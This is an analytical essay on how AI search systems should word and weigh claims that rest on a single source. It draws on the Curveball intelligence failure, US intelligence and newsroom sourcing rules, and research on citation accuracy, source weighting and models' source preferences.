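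The first assessments were careful. In December 2000 the agencies attributed the claim to "credible reporting from a single source" and added that they could not confirm it, much as a cautious AI answer would. By October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told Senate committees that "we know" Iraq had developed the mobile factories. The following month a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment, concluded with high confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons.

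Little new evidence justified this. Three other informants had each supplied a single report about mobile facilities. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report or attached the warning to it, so analysts started using the report again that July. Another took back his story in 2003.

Readers of the estimate could not see any of this. It attributed the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources", which was literally true but badly misleading. It also called Curveball an Iraqi defector whom the agencies considered "credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but a reader without their background would take the word to mean he was reliable.

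The Admiralty code was designed to prevent this confusion. The DIA had not tried to vet Curveball because it thought that was the analysts' job, and the analysts had little to go on except what he said. He arguably should have been graded F for reliability. His reports seemed to deserve a 2 for credibility, because they were detailed and the designs he described were feasible. Merging the two grades into one word made an unvetted source seem reliable because his reports were plausible. Samet's proposal for a single probability carries the same risk, unless the reader can also see the letter grade.

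There were warnings about Curveball. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that the mobile trailers supposedly used, and analysts explained it as a possible Iraqi deception. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, although it was still inclined to believe much of his reporting. In December 2002 some CIA officers argued against relying on him. An analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. Some of it did check out, but one of the doubters pointed out that this showed only that he had been to certain places, and said he might have got other details from public sources.

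Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile factories to the UN Security Council in February 2003 without having heard these doubts. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that the factories had existed. Travel records showed that Curveball was outside Iraq during a 1998 accident he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and the agencies withdrew his reports.

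A presidential commission investigated the failure and reported in 2005. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* quotes the commission's view that "being seduced by a human source who is telling lies" is worse than having no human sources. The commission thought that disclosure alone might not have saved the estimate, because officials might have believed Curveball anyway, but they would at least have known the risk. It also doubted that such a broad conclusion should ever have rested almost entirely on one source to whom the agencies had no access.

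For AI search, the shift from "a single source suggests" to "we know" is at least as worrying as the original lie, and a search system can make that shift within seconds. If one model summarizes the history society's page and a second writes the answer from the summary, either model can drop a "probably" that was on the page. If the first drops it, the second can't detect the omission from the summary.

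### The American rules on sources and probability

Congress had already responded to the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate with a 2004 law that required reviews of how well intelligence reports expressed uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, turned that requirement into two directives in 2007 and rewrote both in 2015.

ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite a source wherever a judgment depends on it. The current version dates from January 22, 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Analysts should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form, and must describe anything that affects its quality, such as its age, its access to the facts, or a motive to deceive. ODNI also strongly encourages them to summarize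 the whole set of sources, including which ones matter most and which really corroborate or contradict one another.

An analyst who followed these rules in 2002 would have found it hard to write only "multiple sensitive sources". The rules would also help with copied web pages, because the analyst should cite the original and could not present the copies as meaningful corroboration.

Under this directive, analysts describe sources in words instead of using the Admiralty letters and numbers. This avoids disputes over what a C means, but the descriptions take more space and readers still have to interpret them. They are meant for officials, and agencies must remove them from versions for public release. The American system therefore offers no precedent for showing detailed source assessments to the general public, as an AI search system would have to do.

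Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), fixes the words for probability. Analysts who express a likelihood in words must choose from this list.

| Permitted terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
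| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale stops at 99%, so no judgment on it is completely certain. Using it would also have shown how far apart Samet's captains were. The captain who gave a "fairly reliable" source a 40% chance would have had to write "unlikely", while the one who gave it 80% would have been on the border between "likely" and "very likely".

ODNI distinguishes likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which describes how solid the basis for that estimate is, including the number and quality of its sources. For the footbridge, a system might put the likelihood of 1931 at 80% but assign low confidence to that figure, because a single entry in the council's minutes could push it close to zero or 100%. If five independent records supported an estimate of 80%, one more would probably change it much less.

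Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. Even professionals find "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" hard to interpret. Kelly and colleagues object that confidence and likelihood are not really separate. They argue that a 99% likelihood leaves almost no room for error, so it makes little sense to combine it with low confidence. This objection is strongest for likelihoods near 0% or 100%. Many claims that rest on a single source belong in the middle of the scale, where the distinction is useful because the confidence level can reflect the lack of a second source.

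The directive is also relevant to refusal. ODNI tells analysts to include every judgment that would be useful to the reader, and not to avoid difficult ones just to reduce their chances of being wrong. An analyst who had only the history society's page could not leave out the date just because it was the only source, but would give the date, explain the uncertainty and, ideally, name the evidence that would change the estimate, such as the council's minutes.

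### Grading by machine

An AI system that followed these practices would first trace the claim to its most original source. It would grade that source on its record for the subject, then grade the claim on how well it fitted other evidence. The claim could get no better than a 2 unless an independent source confirmed it. Only then would the system choose a word or a number. For the footbridge it might write: "The footbridge very likely opened in 1931. My confidence in this estimate is low because it depends on one source." The second sentence tells the user why the system is unsure, which a plain hedge would not do.

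An intelligence service may need years to learn whether an informant is reliable, but a search company can check thousands of a website's statements against well-documented facts in an afternoon. That would make Samet's running record, with separate scores for separate subjects, practical for search systems. Such a record would not help with a site that went up last week, and a patient deceiver could earn a good score by publishing a thousand accurate pages before a false one.

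Developers can't use a retrieval score as a confidence level, because it doesn't measure reliability. They also can't just borrow the reliability factors that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used to rerank documents. A factor of 0.95 for peer-reviewed work moves a paper up the list, but it doesn't mean that 95% of the claims in such papers are true.

*Admiralty Scale* already provides each letter and number as a tag that programs can read. If a system attached F6 to a page at the start, the tag could stay with the claim through every summary, whereas a hedging adverb might be dropped. The system would also need to update the tag when a page was corrected or exposed as a fake, or it would repeat the DIA's mistake with the known fabricator.

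A careful-looking grade can still be wrong. *R0002/2026-03-13/C001* (2026), an entry in a research log from a project on AI-assisted writing, assessed a description of Directive 203 with "High" confidence. It cited an official web page and several secondary sources, which it described as independent. It wrongly concluded that "remote" was not one of the directive's terms for the lowest probabilities; ODNI lists the word as an alternative to "almost no chance". Another entry from 18 days later, *R0052/2026-03-31/C009* (2026), gets this right. Reading the directive itself would have been a better check than citing several sources and assigning a high grade.

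American intelligence officers now have rules for using AI. Federal News Network reports that ODNI's standard for open-source intelligence, issued in 2017 and revised in 2024, covers how officers should cite AI-generated reporting. Pangea Research, which writes about open-source work, says the standard also covers how analysts should document their use of AI tools. These rules are sensible because an analyst who cites a chatbot's answer and the web page behind it as two sources has found only one.

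A developer can test whether a model's stated confidence depends on its evidence by changing the source and keeping the claim the same. The same sentence about the footbridge could appear on the history society's page, on an anonymous blog and on a site known for invented stories. If the model gives 80% each time, its stated confidence does not depend on the source. A model could pass this test by ranking the three sources correctly and still be far too confident in all of them. Samet's captains similarly agreed on the ranking of grades but not on what the grades meant.

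Stated confidence is harder to check for single-source claims than for most others, because the truth is often unknown. If a system assigns 75% confidence to each of a thousand obscure dates, somebody has to find out how many were right, and the easiest to check are those for which a second source later turned up. A researcher could instead take well-documented facts and hide every page but one. The answers would then be known, but a single page may be more reliable about a fact that many people have written about than about one that only one person recorded. A confidence level that proved accurate for famous bridges could therefore be too high for a footbridge in a small town.

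## The case for naming the source and saying it stands alone

Under a third policy, the system names its source and says it found no other. For example, it writes, "According to the local history society, the footbridge opened in 1931. I found no other source for the date." Anyone can check that the society's page gives 1931, even if nobody ever establishes when the footbridge opened. The system neither withholds the date nor estimates how likely it is to be right. Langlois and Seignobos similarly allowed historians with a single document to write "Thucydides states" but nothing stronger.

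Both sentences describe information the system has, namely the text of a page and the results of its own search. A reader can test the first by opening the link and the second by searching again. "About 75% confident" is much harder to test, because a single answer can't show whether the number was right.

The policy also leaves the judgment to the reader, who may have information the system lacks. Someone who grew up in the town might know that the society owns the builder's papers, or that its website is full of typing errors, but can't use that knowledge if the answer says only "probably 1931". Readers also need different amounts of certainty, and the system usually has no way to identify what kind of reader is asking. A pupil can put the date straight into a school project, while an engineer estimating the age of the steel would want to see the council's records first.

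But naming a source helps only readers who recognize it, and a system can truthfully attribute almost anything to somebody. "According to Thomas Germain's website, he is the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs" is a true sentence. A system that attributed every claim and did nothing else would rarely be wrong but would repeat any nonsense it found. The policy therefore needs rules, like those newsrooms already have, about which sources are worth repeating and how to describe them.

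### How newsrooms handle a single source

News agencies worry most about single sources when the source is anonymous. Reuters' *Standards & Values* says named sources are preferable because they are responsible for what they say, and that two or more sources are better than one. Reuters runs a story from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, with special authorization, when the source is trusted, has direct knowledge and gives credible information.

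An older Reuters handbook, in a copy from 2011, explains how the authorization worked. A supervisor had to be satisfied that the source was authoritative, and considered the track records of the source and the reporter. The source had to be a policymaker or participant with first-hand knowledge, or an official representative. The supervisor's approval appeared on the outgoing story, so later editors knew a senior journalist had checked the sourcing.

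The Associated Press (AP, 2024) requires more than one source when the sourcing is anonymous, and holds stories while reporters look for more sources. It makes a rare exception for an authoritative figure who gives detailed information. The 2009 version of the rule did not include the words "when sourcing is anonymous", but it was already listed with the rules on anonymous sources.

The BBC's *Sourcing Text and Pictures*, an older guide for its news website, sets a general rule of two independent sources for any story but allows exceptions. A BBC correspondent generally counts as enough, and so does an AP report of a White House statement. For breaking news, one source may be enough if the story clearly attributes the claim and says that it is unconfirmed. Even then, the BBC says its journalists must go and find a second source rather than wait for one when a major story breaks.

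The closest precedent for the footbridge answer is the older Reuters rule on "pickups", which are reports taken from other news organizations. A pickup must name the outlet and, if Reuters can't confirm the report, make clear that Reuters tried. When another outlet's report is moving a market, Reuters publishes at once and says that it hasn't confirmed the report but is checking it. The reporter must have seen the original report, because a trader's account of it may be wrong. Reuters doesn't wait for confirmation because traders need to know immediately why prices are moving. Someone who has to decide tonight whether to take two medicines together also needs a quick answer.

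These rules support the disclosure policy less than they seem to, because newsrooms screen a source before they quote it. The history society would probably pass, since it is a real organization that gives the date under its own name. The Brownsville company's website also has a name on it, but there was no trace of its executives, which makes it closer to an anonymous source. AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* bans quotations from social media posts if the poster's real identity is unknown. A search system that copied this rule would have to find out whether a real person or organization was behind a page before treating it as a named source. Germain's page would still pass, because he is a real reporter.

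Attribution also doesn't remove responsibility for spreading a false claim. Reuters warned its journalists that passing on someone else's defamatory remark could make the agency as liable as the person who made it. The BBC was wary of stories that a news agency had taken from a local newspaper, because publishing them would add to their credibility. A widely used search system can also add credibility to claims from an obscure website. "According to one website, Dr. Smith committed fraud" still introduces the accusation to everyone who asks about Dr. Smith, so the case for withholding such accusations remains strong.

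Newsrooms can also correct their errors for roughly the same audience. When a single source turned out to be wrong, the BBC's policy was to acknowledge the error in later stories, at least for a couple of hours. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a search system will probably never see a correction, even though the system may give the next person a better answer.

### Choosing the words

AP requires attribution for any disputable fact that its own journalists did not witness, gather or confirm. The attribution belongs in the same sentence, just before or after the fact. A small link at the end of a paragraph wouldn't meet this standard.

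A system should add "I found no other source" only to disputable claims, because readers would soon stop noticing it if it followed every sentence. The staff handbook sets its own rules, so "The handbook allows 16 weeks of parental leave" is enough.

Reuters normally put the news before the source, but put the source first for allegations, weak sources and doubtful stories picked up from other outlets. Putting the source first also seems better for a claim with only one source. "The footbridge opened in 1931, according to the history society" starts by stating the date as fact, and a hurried reader or a program that shortens the answer might keep only that part.

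Vague attribution is not much better than none. The BBC tells its journalists that "reportedly" isn't enough. Reuters rejected "reliable sources" on the grounds that nobody would quote an unreliable one, and it still forbids the plural "sources" when there is only one. If a search found the history society's page and three blogs that had copied it, "several sources give 1931" would break the spirit of the Reuters rule. It would be accurate to say "The history society gives 1931, and three blogs appear to repeat its date."

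A short description of the source can give readers some of the information a grade would. When AP uses anonymous material, it wants the source described specifically enough to establish credibility and, where relevant, motive. A search system could write: "The company's own website lists more than 850 employees. I found no independent record of them." The phrase "the company's own website" shows readers who benefits from the claim without a numerical grade.

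The statement that the source stands alone also needs careful wording. Reuters discouraged the phrase "it was not known", because often only the reporter did not know. In its example of a robbery, the robber knows who did it. "There is no other source for the date" makes the same mistake, since the date may also be in the council's paper minutes at the town hall. "I found no other source" is accurate, but the reader can't tell whether the system ran one query or fifty. It would be better to add where the system looked: "I also searched the council's website and the local newspaper's archive."

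### What attribution tests measure

Researchers who study citations in AI answers usually ask something narrower than a news editor would, namely whether the cited document supports the statement. Two measures became common in 2023:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{all statements that need support}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

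Suppose an answer about the footbridge makes four statements. It gives the opening year, the builder and the cost, each with a link to the history society's page, and says without a link that the bridge replaced a ferry. The page confirms the year and the builder but doesn't mention the cost. Recall is 2 out of 4, because the statements about the cost and the ferry have no support. Precision is 2 out of 3, because one of the three links doesn't support its statement.

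The check is harder when a system works in several steps. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method that works backwards from the answer. It splits the answer into separate claims and searches the texts the model used directly for sentences relevant to each claim. A language model then judges each claim as fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive. The method repeats this with the texts those came from, until it reaches the original documents or finds too little support to continue.

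VeriTrail can catch the kind of dropped caveat that helped Curveball's story be accepted as fact. If a summary drops the "probably" from the history society's page, the summary fully supports the final answer but the page does not. VeriTrail would then identify the summary as the step that probably introduced the unsupported certainty.

Suppose the bridge opened in 1913 and a volunteer at the society typed 1931 by mistake. The page, the summary and the answer all give 1931. Every step passes with perfect recall and precision, but the date is 18 years out. Metropolitansky and Larson treat the original documents as ground truth, so by definition an error can't come from them. That is reasonable for a tool meant to catch models adding claims that aren't in their documents, but it means a company can't use a high citation score as evidence that its answers are true.

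The qualified answer, "According to the local history society, the footbridge opened in 1931", passes the same test and remains true despite the typing error, but it scores no higher than the flat assertion. If the answer also said "I found no other source for the date", a grader who scored every sentence would penalize it, because no document supports that statement. Recall would fall from 1 to 1/2. To avoid this, a benchmark has to exempt statements about the search or check them against a log of it. Otherwise, a developer who trains a system to get high citation scores may train it not to disclose that it found only one source.

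### How often citations hold up

Naming the source is useful only if the system accurately reports what the source says. If the history society never gave a date, "According to the history society, the footbridge opened in 1931" contains two mistakes, one about the bridge and one about the society.

In the 2026 tests of Google's AI Overviews described earlier, Xu and colleagues found 11% of claims unsupported, and Oumi found about a third unsupported. Oumi's other figures imply that roughly half of the overviews gave the right answer but included at least one claim that their sources did not support. A reader who checks the citations may therefore find some that don't support the claims, even when the main answer is right.

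Specialized tools have similar problems. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that AI tools for legal research hallucinated on 17% to about a third of queries, even though they retrieved documents. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools drew on professional legal databases, so unreliable websites can't explain the result.

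Earlier studies reported worse results. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the answers of four AI search engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. On ALCE, a benchmark that Tianyu Gao and colleagues published the same year, even the best models' answers lacked complete citation support about half the time on one set of questions needing long answers. Citations have probably improved since then, but the studies used different questions and units, so the difference between 51.5% and Xu and colleagues' result doesn't reliably measure progress.

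None of these percentages measures how often a system tells the reader that a source stands alone. There is less evidence on that, and it is less encouraging. Most of the answers that used Guerra and colleagues' planted stories carried no warning, and Zhao and colleagues found many correct answers that cited the same evidence root more than once. Some of those answers may also have had independent support, but where they didn't, the reader saw several links when the honest disclosure would have been "one source".

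### When the citation comes after the answer

An accurate citation can still mislead readers about where an answer came from. Some systems choose an answer first and then look for a page that supports it. Even when a model is given the page first, it may already have learned the answer in training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that agreement between an answer and a retrieved passage therefore does not show that the passage produced the answer.

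If a passage names Paris and a model would also answer "Paris" from memory, its answer doesn't show which source it used. Changing the passage to name Rome makes the two sources conflict, so the answer shows which one the model followed. Yu and colleagues tried this on 120 questions for which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, already had a stored answer. With the agreeing passage, it gave the expected answer 119 times. With the altered passage, it followed the passage 75 times, kept its stored answer 37 times and gave some other response 8 times.

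For those 37 questions, a link to the agreeing passage would have passed a support test, even though the model gave the same answer when a passage contradicted it. The model may still have used the agreeing passage along with its memory. How often it keeps its stored answer also depends heavily on the questions. On a second set, the same model did so in only 43 of 779 cases.

The model probably has no stored date for a footbridge in a small town, so the retrieved page is more likely to be the real basis for the answer. A reader can take "according to the history society" more literally when the claim is more obscure. For a well-known fact, the model's memory may contain information from other sources that it can't name. "I found no other source" would then describe the search correctly but understate what the answer rests on.

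Models are poor at reporting which document they used, so instead of asking, the system could remove the page and repeat the question. If the model still answers 1931, the page wasn't necessary for the answer, although the model may have learned that from an older copy of the same page.

A model can also draw its own conclusion and attribute it to the source. Liu and colleagues argue that retrieval makes it possible to check what sources say, but not how the model reasons about them. Suppose the history society's page says that work on the bridge began in spring 1930 and took about a year. A model might reasonably infer that the bridge opened in 1931, but "According to the history society, the bridge opened in 1931" would credit the society with a date it never gave. The model should instead write: "The society says that work began in spring 1930 and took about a year, which suggests that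 the bridge opened in 1931." The reader can then see which part comes from the society and which part the model inferred, and can object that a bridge may open some time after it is finished.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as guidance organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An unqualified "1931" based on one unfamiliar page arguably falls short of that.

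"Probably 1931" might satisfy the honesty value as well as naming the source would, so honesty doesn't decide between hedging and qualifying. Human agency, another of the five values, gives some reason to prefer qualifying. Newsroom America describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A reader who knows the date comes from the history society can do more with it than one who has only been told it is likely.

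In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to express no more and no less confidence than it has. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic also asks Claude to be suitably skeptical of content from unreliable websites and, when helping a journalist, to source and check facts as an exemplary journalist would. None of these passages sets a rule for claims with only one source. The passage about journalists comes closest, because a journalist who followed Reuters' or the BBC's guidance would disclose that a claim was unconfirmed.

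Google's published rules deal more with which pages its systems use than with how they word an answer. Its spam policy applies to the people who publish pages. After the overview about eating rocks, Google announced that it had limited the use of satire and improved its detection of nonsensical questions that shouldn't get an overview. These measures may keep out some bad pages, but they don't cover how to word an answer when the system has only one page and that page was written in good faith.

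*DUET* suggests that its agents use the wording "confirmed in one retrieved source", which is more specific than any of these rules. A BBC editor would probably strike out "confirmed", because the figure came from that page and confirming it would take a second source.

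## The case for judging the source and ignoring the count

Suppose a country's tenancy law gives tenants 30 days to object to a rent increase, but ten advice websites say 14 days because they all describe an older version of the law. A system that counted sources would wrongly tell tenants they had 14 days, and more websites repeating the old limit would not make that answer correct.

Under a fourth policy, a system judges how good its source is for the question and ignores how many other sources agree. It would state the 30-day limit without qualification even if the law were its only source, and it would refuse to repeat Germain's hot-dog ranking no matter how many blogs had copied it. If the history society had a good enough record on local dates, the system would write "The footbridge opened in 1931" without adding a caveat.

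The main argument for this policy is that a special rule for lone sources treats the number of sources as a measure of their quality, and so gets some easy cases backwards. A two-source rule would withhold a date from a carefully kept town archive but assert one that two careless travel blogs had each guessed. A simple probability calculation shows that one strong source can outweigh two weak ones. A high source count is also easier to fake than a good record, which takes years to build. In the Iraq estimate, an honest rating of Curveball's reliability would have helped more than any number of extra informants.

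### When one document is enough

Some documents, like the staff handbook, create the facts they contain. A law sets the deadline for an objection, and a contract sets a price. Other documents come close because an organization is responsible for keeping the record. A trial registry, for example, is a public database in which researchers describe a medical trial, ideally before it starts. The registry entry is the best evidence of what they said they would measure, and a news story based on it adds no further evidence.

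Even these documents are authoritative only about certain questions.

| Document | Enough on its own for | Not enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Law in force | What the law requires | Whether landlords obey it |
| Trial registry entry | What the researchers planned to measure | Whether the drug works |
| Company's leave policy | How many weeks employees may take | Whether managers let them take it |
| Product manual | Which fuse the machine needs | How long the machine will last |
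| Court judgment | What the court decided | Whether the defendant really did it |

Before it relies on one of these, a system still has to check that the law is genuine, applies where the user lives and hasn't changed. It may have to search again, this time for an amendment or a court ruling on what the law means, and a blog that agrees with the law doesn't help.

For other claims, one document is not enough, however respectable its author. A company has an obvious interest in the figures it publishes for its employee numbers or its products' battery life. A well-run medical trial can produce a freak result, so doctors want to see it repeated. Contested events are harder still, because a police force may describe a violent demonstration honestly but leave out everything its officers couldn't see, and the demonstrators may do the same.

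A defender of the policy can reply that these are all judgments about sources. The company is a poor source on its own size, so the system should refuse to assert the figure, and no count is needed. This reply works for the company but less well for the demonstration, where no single account is good enough but several together might be. The number of accounts matters there, and so does how much their authors' positions differed.

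### A vote that gives better sources more weight

A system that finds several documents can judge its sources and still let them vote. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe a method called RA-RAG that gives each source a weight and works out the weights without any human fact-checking. Before anyone uses the system, it does the following:

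1. It gives every source the same weight and answers a set of test questions separately from each source's documents, with "I don't know" where the documents don't help.
2. For each question, it picks the answer with the most weight behind it.
3. It scores each source by how often its answers match the winning ones, leaving out the "I don't know" replies.
4. It turns the scores into new weights and repeats the process from step 2 until the weights settle.

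In symbols, source $i$ gets a score $w_i$ and a weight $v_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{answers from source } i \text{ that match the winner}}{\text{questions that source } i \text{ answers}} \qquad\qquad v_i = N w_i - 1$$

Here $N$ is the number of sources. With six sources, one that matches the winning answer a sixth of the time gets a weight of zero, and one that matches less often gets a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer.

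To answer a real question, the system works down the list from the most reliable source, stops once four sources have answered, and takes a weighted vote. One test question was when season 8 of the TV series *Shameless* would return. Three of six sources had no answer. Two with estimated scores of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018, and one with a score of 0.89 gave November 2017. A plain vote picks 2018 by two to one. The formula gives the two weak sources a combined weight of 1.48 and the strong one 4.34, so the system correctly picks 2017. A rule that required two sources to agree would have picked 2018.

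Hwang and colleagues also ran a harsher test with nine artificial sources. Good sources gave true information 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, and each source covered about 60% of the questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that the small model Llama 3 8B answered correctly on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. It includes results for RobustRAG, the keyword-counting system described earlier.

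| Bad sources out of nine | Plain vote | RobustRAG | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 67.6 | 73.7 |
| 4 | 63.4 | 45.7 | 69.6 |
| 7 | 32.7 | 20.1 | 55.8 |

Weighting sources by their estimated reliability made no real difference when nearly all of them were good. With seven bad sources, it did as well as a version given every source's true reliability.

The method could use agreement to find the two good sources among seven bad ones because the researchers chose the bad sources' answers at random. For each question, a bad source gave one of nine wrong answers, so two bad sources rarely agreed, while two good ones usually did. But false claims on the web often spread by copying. If the seven bad sources had copied their answers from one another, they would have won most of the votes in step 2, and the algorithm would have rated the two good sources as unreliable. Hwang and colleagues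 built every source independently, so they didn't test the method on sources that copy.

The method also has to separate answers found in a source from answers the model remembered, because a correct answer from memory can make a bad source look reliable. RA-RAG therefore has a filter that replaces any answer the documents don't support with "I don't know". In one test, removing the filter cut accuracy from 53.7% to 49.0%.

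To test the scoring on real sources, Hwang and colleagues compared claims by two politicians and a breaking-news account on X with Google News results. Fact-checkers had found 16.5% of the first politician's claims true, and the method estimated 17.5%. For the second politician the figures were 60.6% and 53.9%, and for the X account 73.8% and 66.0%. The method ranked the three sources correctly, and its estimates were fairly close. But it judged individual posts from the X account correctly only 79.5% of the time, against more than 93% for the politicians' claims, because few other sources had covered such recent news. Hwang and colleagues expect the same difficulty with specialized subjects, which, along with recent news, are where lone sources are most common.

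With only one relevant page, RA-RAG has the same problem as RobustRAG, because that page determines the answer whatever its weight. Using RA-RAG to judge a lone source would require adding a minimum score below which the system refuses to answer.

### Telling the model about its sources

In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called CONFACT to test whether a model does better when it is told who wrote each document. They started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already rated, turned each into a yes-or-no question and saved the top ten Google results. GPT-4 then sorted the pages into those that supported the claim and those that refuted it, and found both kinds for 611 claims. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of these and rated each source's credibility from 1 to 5.

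The annotators rated as trustworthy about 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, had marked as unreliable. Reliability scores collected from ordinary readers may therefore be too high.

Accuracy is a poor guide to the results because the correct answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 claims, so a program that always answered "no" would score 79.5%. A majority vote among passages scored about the same, probably for much the same reason. Ge and colleagues also report an F1 score, which weights performance on the true and the false claims equally. The table gives F1 for two open models that answered directly, with credibility information from Media Bias/Fact Check.

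| How the system used the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Dropped poorly rated sources | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Added the rating to each passage's search score | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Put a description of the source beside each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |

The last method helps, but only slightly. Llama scored 68.5 when asked to reason step by step with no source information. Adding the rating to the search score made results worse, probably because passages from reputable sites were often less relevant to the claim than passages from poor ones. This is a practical problem for the whole policy, since even an excellent source doesn't help if it doesn't answer the question.

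People found the task hard too. Four researchers judged a sample of 20 claims and got about half right, whether or not they saw the ratings, and they often answered "unsure". The sample is far too small to show whether ratings help people, but it suggests that knowing a source's name and reputation often isn't enough to decide between conflicting documents.

### What models do without instructions

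Models already give some sources more weight than others, even when nobody has scored the sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured this in 13 open-weight models. They used invented subjects, such as people, buildings and products, so that the models couldn't know the answers from training. Each of their 7,440 conflict pairs consisted of two descriptions that differed in one detail, such as a woman's date of birth, and the model had to choose between them.

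The measure is the change in the model's choice when the sources appear:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

Suppose a model gives version A a probability, $P(A)$, of 50% when neither description has a source. The researchers then attribute A to a government registry and B to a social media user, and $P(A)$ rises to 70%. The source preference is +20 percentage points. Subtracting the original 50% removes any preference the model had for the detail itself. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because many models tend to pick the first version or the last.

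Overall, the models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals, whether named people or social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favored newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. Most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when the researchers offered it, although nothing in the descriptions could answer the question.

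The ranking was fragile, so it offers less support for a policy of judging sources than it first appears to. When two social media accounts each supplied a copy of the same description, every model preferred their version to the government agency's, with an average shift of 33.9 points. The models were responding mostly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it, so the shift can't be defended as a sensible response to a second witness. Printing the description once under both accounts' names produced a shift of only 6.2 points, and the models still preferred the government. Printing it twice under one account's name produced a shift of 30.0 points and reversed the preference again.

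Langlois and Seignobos warned against counting a hundred printed copies as a hundred documents, and these models came close to doing that. A developer could tell a model to ignore the count and still get answers that depended on it. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition, which helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

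Retraining worked better. The researchers kept an unchanged copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and recorded its answers when each description appeared once. They then trained a second copy to give the same answers when one description appeared twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to about 9.6, a 79.2% reduction, in conflicts between a government source and no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The training had used only newspapers and named people, so the effect carried over to kinds of source it hadn't included. Nobody knows yet whether it carries over to larger models, or to ordinary web pages that repeat a claim in different words.

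The fix makes a model's preferences steadier without making them right. Preferring a government agency is reasonable for a date of birth, but it would be a terrible rule for a massacre that the government carried out and one survivor described. Schuster and colleagues similarly warn that institutional views can drown out marginalized people who are more credible. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that a model's preference for a source can completely override the content of its text, and that simple prompts often fail to correct this. Such a model is relying on reputation, which is only part of judging a source.

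### Where the scores come from

Anyone who proposes to ignore the count has to explain how the system knows that a source is good. RA-RAG estimates a source's reliability by checking how often it agrees with the others. The objection is that if reliability is just past agreement, the policy still depends on counting, only at an earlier stage.

Other ways of getting scores also have problems. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave each type of source a fixed factor, so the most careful blog gets the same factor as the most careless one. *ReliableRAG* (2026) has a language model rate each document's credibility from 0 to 10. But a model's rating may not reliably predict even which source the model itself will follow. In 38 of the 195 comparisons that Schuster and colleagues ran, models named one source as more credible but followed the other when answering questions.

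Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, accept the objection and put agreement first. Their system scores each claim $c$ like this:

$$s(c) = \log(1 + n) + \alpha \cdot \text{trust} + \beta \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Here $n$ is the number of retrieved claims that support $c$. The trust term is deliberately weak so that one respected website can't override broad disagreement. For a lone claim, the first term is zero, because $\log 1 = 0$. If the surviving claims come from too few websites or contradict one another too much, the system discards everything it retrieved and answers from memory.

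In tests, this raised GPT-4o-mini's average factuality score from 53.9 with ordinary RAG to 83.4 when half the passages were false, and from 39.9 to 78.0 when all of them were. But the same model scored 75.9 with no documents, so nearly all the benefit in the second case came from discarding the documents. That works for a famous person's biography, but the model has no memory of the footbridge to fall back on, and its memory of a recently changed law may be out of date. Eletter and colleagues also admit that their system may rate a coordinated falsehood, repeated across sites, as trustworthy.

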